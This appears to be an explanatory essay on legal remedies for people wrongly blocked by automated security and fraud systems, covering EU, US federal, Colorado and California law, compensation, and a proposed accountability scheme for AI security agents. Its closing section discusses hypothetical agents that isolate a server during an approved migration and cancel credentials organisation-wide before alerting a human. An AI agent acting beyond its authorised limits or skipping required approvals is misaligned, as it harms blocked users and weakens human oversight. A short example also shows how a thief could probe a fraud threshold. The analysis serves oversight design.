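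The list also includes AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. This exclusion would normally cover an agent that isolates infected computers at a power company. An agent that also controlled the plant's equipment would be harder to classify. Even if an agent did count as a safety component, a person it blocked would have no right to an explanation under the Act, because that right does not extend to the infrastructure category.

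Systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential public benefits are on the high-risk list, with no similar exception for fraud. A European counterpart of Michigan's MiDAS would probably have to meet all the duties for high-risk systems.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed those duties from August 2026. They will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys from August 2, 2028. The delay makes little difference to people blocked by a typical security agent, since the duties would not have covered it anyway. It affects benefit claimants more, because they must wait another sixteen months for the duties to protect them.

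### Immunity for blocking tools in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, provides two immunities for blocking. The first covers a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The second covers anyone who gives others the technical means to restrict such material, and does not mention good faith.

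In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the federal appeals court for the western states applied the second immunity to security software. Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed a program that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's product blocked the program as potentially harmful, and Zango sued over the lost business. The court held that Kaspersky was immune because it gave its customers a filtering tool. One judge agreed with the result but warned that a company could abuse such broad protection to block its competitors.

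That problem came before the same court ten years later in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*. Malwarebytes had begun to flag its rival Enigma's security programs as potentially unwanted, and Enigma alleged that it did so to win customers. Two of the three judges held that the immunity does not cover blocking driven by anticompetitive motives. At that stage they had to assume the allegations were true, so they did not decide whether Malwarebytes had acted unfairly. In 2023 the court let part of the case continue, holding that calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" can be a factual claim, which Enigma could try to prove false.

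The exception is narrow. In 2020 a federal district court in California dismissed a similar suit by the software company Asurvio because Asurvio did not compete directly with Malwarebytes. A security vendor whose malware detector misclassifies a file by accident, as happened at SentinelOne, would therefore probably still be immune if the file's maker sued.

All three plaintiffs were software companies, so it is less clear what the immunity means for a wrongly blocked person. The law protects restrictions on access to "material", a word that fits a quarantined file well, a computer cut off from the network less well, and frozen money hardly at all. Other laws may also give the person a claim. The Bank of America order, for instance, relied on rules that require banks to investigate disputed payments.

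### Exemptions in Colorado and California

Two US states have written broader rules on automated decisions, and businesses must comply with both from January 1, 2027. Colorado's governor signed the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. The firm noted that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but on November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the date as January 1.

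The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits. If technology materially influences a decision to refuse or withdraw one of these, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then request correction of wrong personal data and a "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". A company could test whether reviewers meet this last condition, which requires them to avoid automation bias, by planting wrongful blocks among the cases they review.

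However, the company must conduct this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that makes a million blocks a day could argue that it cannot afford to review them, much as Bank of America called detailed account reviews "unmanageable".

The Act doesn't cover most wrongful blocks, because it excludes antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters from the technology it regulates. It also excludes content moderation and activities related to cybersecurity or fraud prevention from the decisions it covers. Suppose a bank refuses one customer a loan because of a low automated score, and another customer loses an account because the bank's fraud filter made a mistake. Under the Act, the first customer can ask for a human review but the second can't, although losing a main bank account may do more harm than being refused a loan.

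The fraud exclusion covers fraud prevention technologies, "including" identity verification, monitoring and reporting controls "required under state or federal law". The more natural reading is that legally required controls are only examples, but a court could read the closing words as limiting the whole exclusion to those controls.

Enforcement is also weak for the people affected. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act's disclosure and review duties, and the Act creates no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. The legislature gave the attorney general's department \$46,190 to implement the Act in the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

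The rules that fill in the details were still in draft in late October. Crenshaw's (2026) letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for businesses to have at least twelve months after publication to comply. The attorney general had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

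According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, California's rules, issued under its privacy law, took effect on January 1, 2026, but the agency gave businesses another year to comply with the part on automated decisions. The rules apply only to businesses that are larger or handle a lot of personal data, and only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business must offer people either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a human who can reverse it.

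An opt-out would defeat the purpose of a fraud filter, because thieves would use it. National Law Review lists an exception for technology used exclusively to detect security incidents, prevent fraud or protect physical safety. That exception may be left over from an earlier draft, as the adopted section on opt-outs appears to include exceptions only for human appeals and certain school and workplace decisions. If so, a business whose fraud filter denies someone a covered financial service would have to offer a human appeal to avoid providing an opt-out. Many bank customers would still fall outside the rules, because a federal privacy law governs much of the data that banks hold.

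The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed a proposed section on identifying or profiling people by physical or biological traits. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the removal would reduce the evaluations and safeguards required of businesses. Rite Aid's use of facial recognition shows what can happen when a company does not evaluate such a system.

The table shows the likely outcomes under three of these laws for the two bank customers and for two other common cases. Courts have not decided most of these questions.

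| Refusal | GDPR, Article 22 | Digital Services Act | Colorado's Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop isolated for an hour | Effect too small | Not a platform | Cybersecurity excluded |
| Social media account closed over its posts | Covered if the loss is serious | Reason and complaint | Content moderation excluded |
| Bank account closed over suspected fraud | Covered if no human took a real part | Not a platform | Fraud prevention excluded |
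| Loan refused because of a low score | Covered if no human took a real part | Not a platform | Notice and human review |

### Explanations that help attackers

Lawmakers have a serious reason for exempting security tools from the duty to explain, because an explanation that helps an innocent person contest a block can also help an attacker avoid the next one. When Stripe's second fraud model did worse than its first, Manapat partly blamed fraudsters who were adapting. An explanation of what data would have changed the result, as suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, is close to instructions for getting past the filter.

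Such an explanation can save a thief many attempts. Suppose a fraud filter declines first purchases above a secret limit between \$1 and \$1,024. A thief who learns only whether each payment succeeds can halve the range with every attempt and find the limit to the nearest dollar in ten tries. If the seller explains that a purchase of up to \$400 would have gone through, the thief needs only one try. If the thief loses a stolen card with each failed attempt, the explanation also saves several cards.

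The example also supports explaining refusals. Secrecy slowed the thief down but did not keep the limit hidden. Attackers can learn from many accounts, but an honest buyer with one card can't run the same experiment, and most innocent people get only a single refusal. Real filters weigh hundreds of factors, though, and are much harder to work out by trial and error, so a detailed explanation would help a thief more than it does in this example.

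Supporters of explanations can point to many errors that the person affected could have corrected immediately. Michigan's claimants would have recognised the false weekly wages if the agency had shown them the figures. Different accusations call for different evidence, as Dunnagan's case showed, so people who appeal without being told the reason have to guess which accusation to answer. Uber objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but the court found it disproportionate to refuse the drivers any explanation at all.

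The law sometimes forbids a company from explaining a block to the user. A British bank that has reported a customer for suspected money laundering can commit an offence by telling the customer about the report, if this is likely to harm an investigation. Colorado's Act doesn't forbid explanations, but it exempts companies from disclosures that would compromise legally required security or fraud programmes.

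A company can reduce the conflict by revealing facts about the person while keeping the detection rule secret. It might tell an account owner, "We blocked you because of a sign-in from a new device on Tuesday morning." The owner can explain the new device, and a thief learns little about how much the device counted in the decision. This works less well when the fact exposes the method, for example by revealing that the company can recognise a particular piece of criminal software.

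A fuller explanation carries less risk once an account owner has proved their identity in person or through an established contact than it would on the first error page. An employer can verify identity easily because it knows its staff. Verification does not help against a fraudster who uses a real identity, or an employee who really is stealing data.

For the remaining secrets, someone other than the blocked person can review the full reasons for the block. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment assigns this role to a court or data protection authority, and a dispute body could fill it for platforms. The reviewer can test the company's claim that secrecy is necessary, but can't know which innocent explanation the person would have offered. Colorado's rule on trade secrets adds a useful minimum by requiring a company that withholds information on this ground to tell the person it has done so.

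There is a strong case for keeping exact thresholds and weights secret, but a much weaker one for withholding the reason for a block. An attacker who is told that the block was for suspected malware, a stolen account or a false identity learns little new, and an innocent person can hardly appeal without knowing the reason.

### Compensation

A company that blocks a legitimate user by mistake may have acted lawfully and owe nothing if it had good reason for suspicion, followed every procedure and corrected the mistake promptly. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person can claim compensation for financial loss or distress, but must show that the company broke the regulation and that this caused the damage. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The Digital Services Act gives users a similar right to compensation when a platform breaches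 its duties.

Compensation for a wrongful block can be very small. In 2023 the social network X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch user, after an automated system misread his post about EU plans to detect child abuse material. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had broken its contract and failed to give a proper reason, and awarded him less than €2 for the paid features he had lost. In a separate ruling, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The case may have been worth bringing for the principle, but most people would not go to court for that amount.

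In the EU, the company that decides why and how to use personal data normally has primary liability. For a SOC, that is usually the organisation that deployed the agent. A vendor that merely processes data on its behalf is liable only if it breaks its own duties under the GDPR or ignores the organisation's lawful instructions. If several companies are responsible for the same damage, the blocked user can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares. The user therefore doesn't have to work out whether the model or its settings caused the block.

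A new EU directive on defective products also covers software, and member states must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal files. If a security program destroyed someone's family photos, the owner might have a claim against the program's maker. Lost sales or a month without an email account would not be enough for a claim.

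In the United States, claims against a security vendor by its customers' own customers can fail, as lawsuits over CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update suggest. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue a claim of gross negligence against CrowdStrike, which may matter because contracts often cap a vendor's liability for ordinary mistakes. The next month a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit against CrowdStrike by delayed passengers. These cases concerned a faulty update rather than a wrongful block, but passengers could be in the same position if a security agent wrongly isolated an airline's systems.

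### Who answers inside the organisation

Courts can divide responsibility only if somebody kept the evidence. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, an October proposal from South Korea, describe what an organisation would need to record and decide before it lets an AI security agent act. They borrow from the regulation of self-driving cars, where a manufacturer declares the conditions in which a car may drive itself. For a security agent, they write the permitted conditions as

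$$\text{ODD}_{\text{sec}} \subseteq A \times T \times D \times P$$

where $A$ is the set of assets, $T$ the times, $D$ the levels of data sensitivity and $P$ the actions. An agent has authority only for permitted combinations of all four. In their example, it may isolate test computers during supervised normal operation, but needs two people's approval to act on customer-facing services. It may never cancel everyone's login credentials at once. If it lacks current information about planned changes to the network, it can only recommend a response.

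The agent works in one of four states: it only advises, takes actions that staff can quickly reverse, takes high-impact actions under prior authorisation, or is halted. Before it can act, staff must have rehearsed undoing each reversible action. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses that authority until a new rehearsal succeeds. The system writes every input, model version, command and human override to a log that the agent cannot alter.

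Kang and colleagues also quantify human oversight as $P_{\text{int}}$, the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time. If staff did this in 92 of 100 hypothetical drills, the estimate would be 0.92. But $P_{\text{int}}$ does not measure whether the person would notice the mistake. If reviewers recognised only 46% of wrongful blocks, as in Bono's experiment, the chance of a timely correction would be about 42% (0.92 × 0.46).

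After an incident, investigators compare what each party should have done with the records it kept.

| Party | Main duties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation and its SOC supervisor | Set limits, approve high-impact actions, rehearse overrides and reversals | Versions of the limits, approval logs, drill records |
| AI vendor | Test the agent within its limits, disclose weaknesses, deliver safety updates | Model versions, test reports, update records |
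| Managed security provider | Monitor as agreed, preserve records, help investigators | Escalation logs, service reports |

A cloud provider may also be responsible if it fails to deliver usable logs. The first row groups an organisation with an employee who may have had no say in buying the agent or staffing the night shift. Green's warning about reviewers who take the blame would apply here, so a company using the scheme should separate the employee from the organisation.

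In the first of the proposal's two scenarios, an agent detects many files being renamed on an important application server. This can be a sign of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment to restore them. The agent isolates the server, ends its active sessions and freezes the account the application runs under. But staff were moving the files in an approved migration, and the block interrupts a service for customers.

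The investigators first find that the agent acted outside its limits, because the limits the organisation declared did not include the migration period. They then check the logs, which are complete, and find that a human could have intervened in time and that staff had rehearsed the reversal. The deploying organisation is mainly responsible because it had not connected its schedule of planned changes to the agent. The supplier also has to explain why its detector was so sensitive to a harmless change. The agent loses its protected status for that response until the organisation fixes the problem.

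The proposal expresses the deploying organisation's share of accountability as

$$L = \alpha\,[\text{outside limits}] + \beta\,(1-P_{\text{int}}) + \gamma\,[\text{required safeguard failed}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. With all three weights set to 1 and $P_{\text{int}}$ at 0.92, the false isolation scores 1 + 0.08 + 0 = 1.08. The formula helps to organise an investigation and does not calculate damages. Kang and colleagues leave the weights to policymakers.

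The result depends on a questionable classification. The scenario treats the response as reversible, but elsewhere the proposal lists freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. Two people must approve high-impact actions that affect accounts or customer services, and the scenario mentions no such approval. If investigators counted the lack of approval as a failed safeguard, the score would rise to 2.08, and the audit would no longer find that human oversight had worked.

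The limits also have an exception that could permit this mistake. A strong sign of ransomware, together with recent proof that the system is trustworthy, can temporarily allow the agent to isolate production machines that are normally off limits. In the scenario, that sign was the false alarm. Kang and colleagues would therefore require two independent indicators of ransomware and let the agent only give advice when information about planned changes is missing. The indicators would have to be truly independent, unlike the antivirus products that copied one another's verdicts.

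The second scenario shows a worse failure of oversight. A clock error during maintenance makes many employees' login codes fail. The agent mistakes this for an attack, cancels credentials across the organisation, and alerts a human only afterwards. The proposed remedy is to take that power away from the agent and use narrower measures, such as an extra identity check or a limit on login attempts.

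In both scenarios, the audit results follow from assumptions about invented incidents rather than data from a working SOC. Kang and colleagues do not claim that meeting their conditions gives an organisation legal immunity. Their scheme could still help a court, because it identifies the records needed to show whether the organisation took reasonable care.

The scheme does not include the blocked person as a party. It is modeled partly on British law on self-driving cars, which treats victims better. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer generally pays the injured person first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. No comparable arrangement exists for someone who loses income because a security agent disabled the wrong account.
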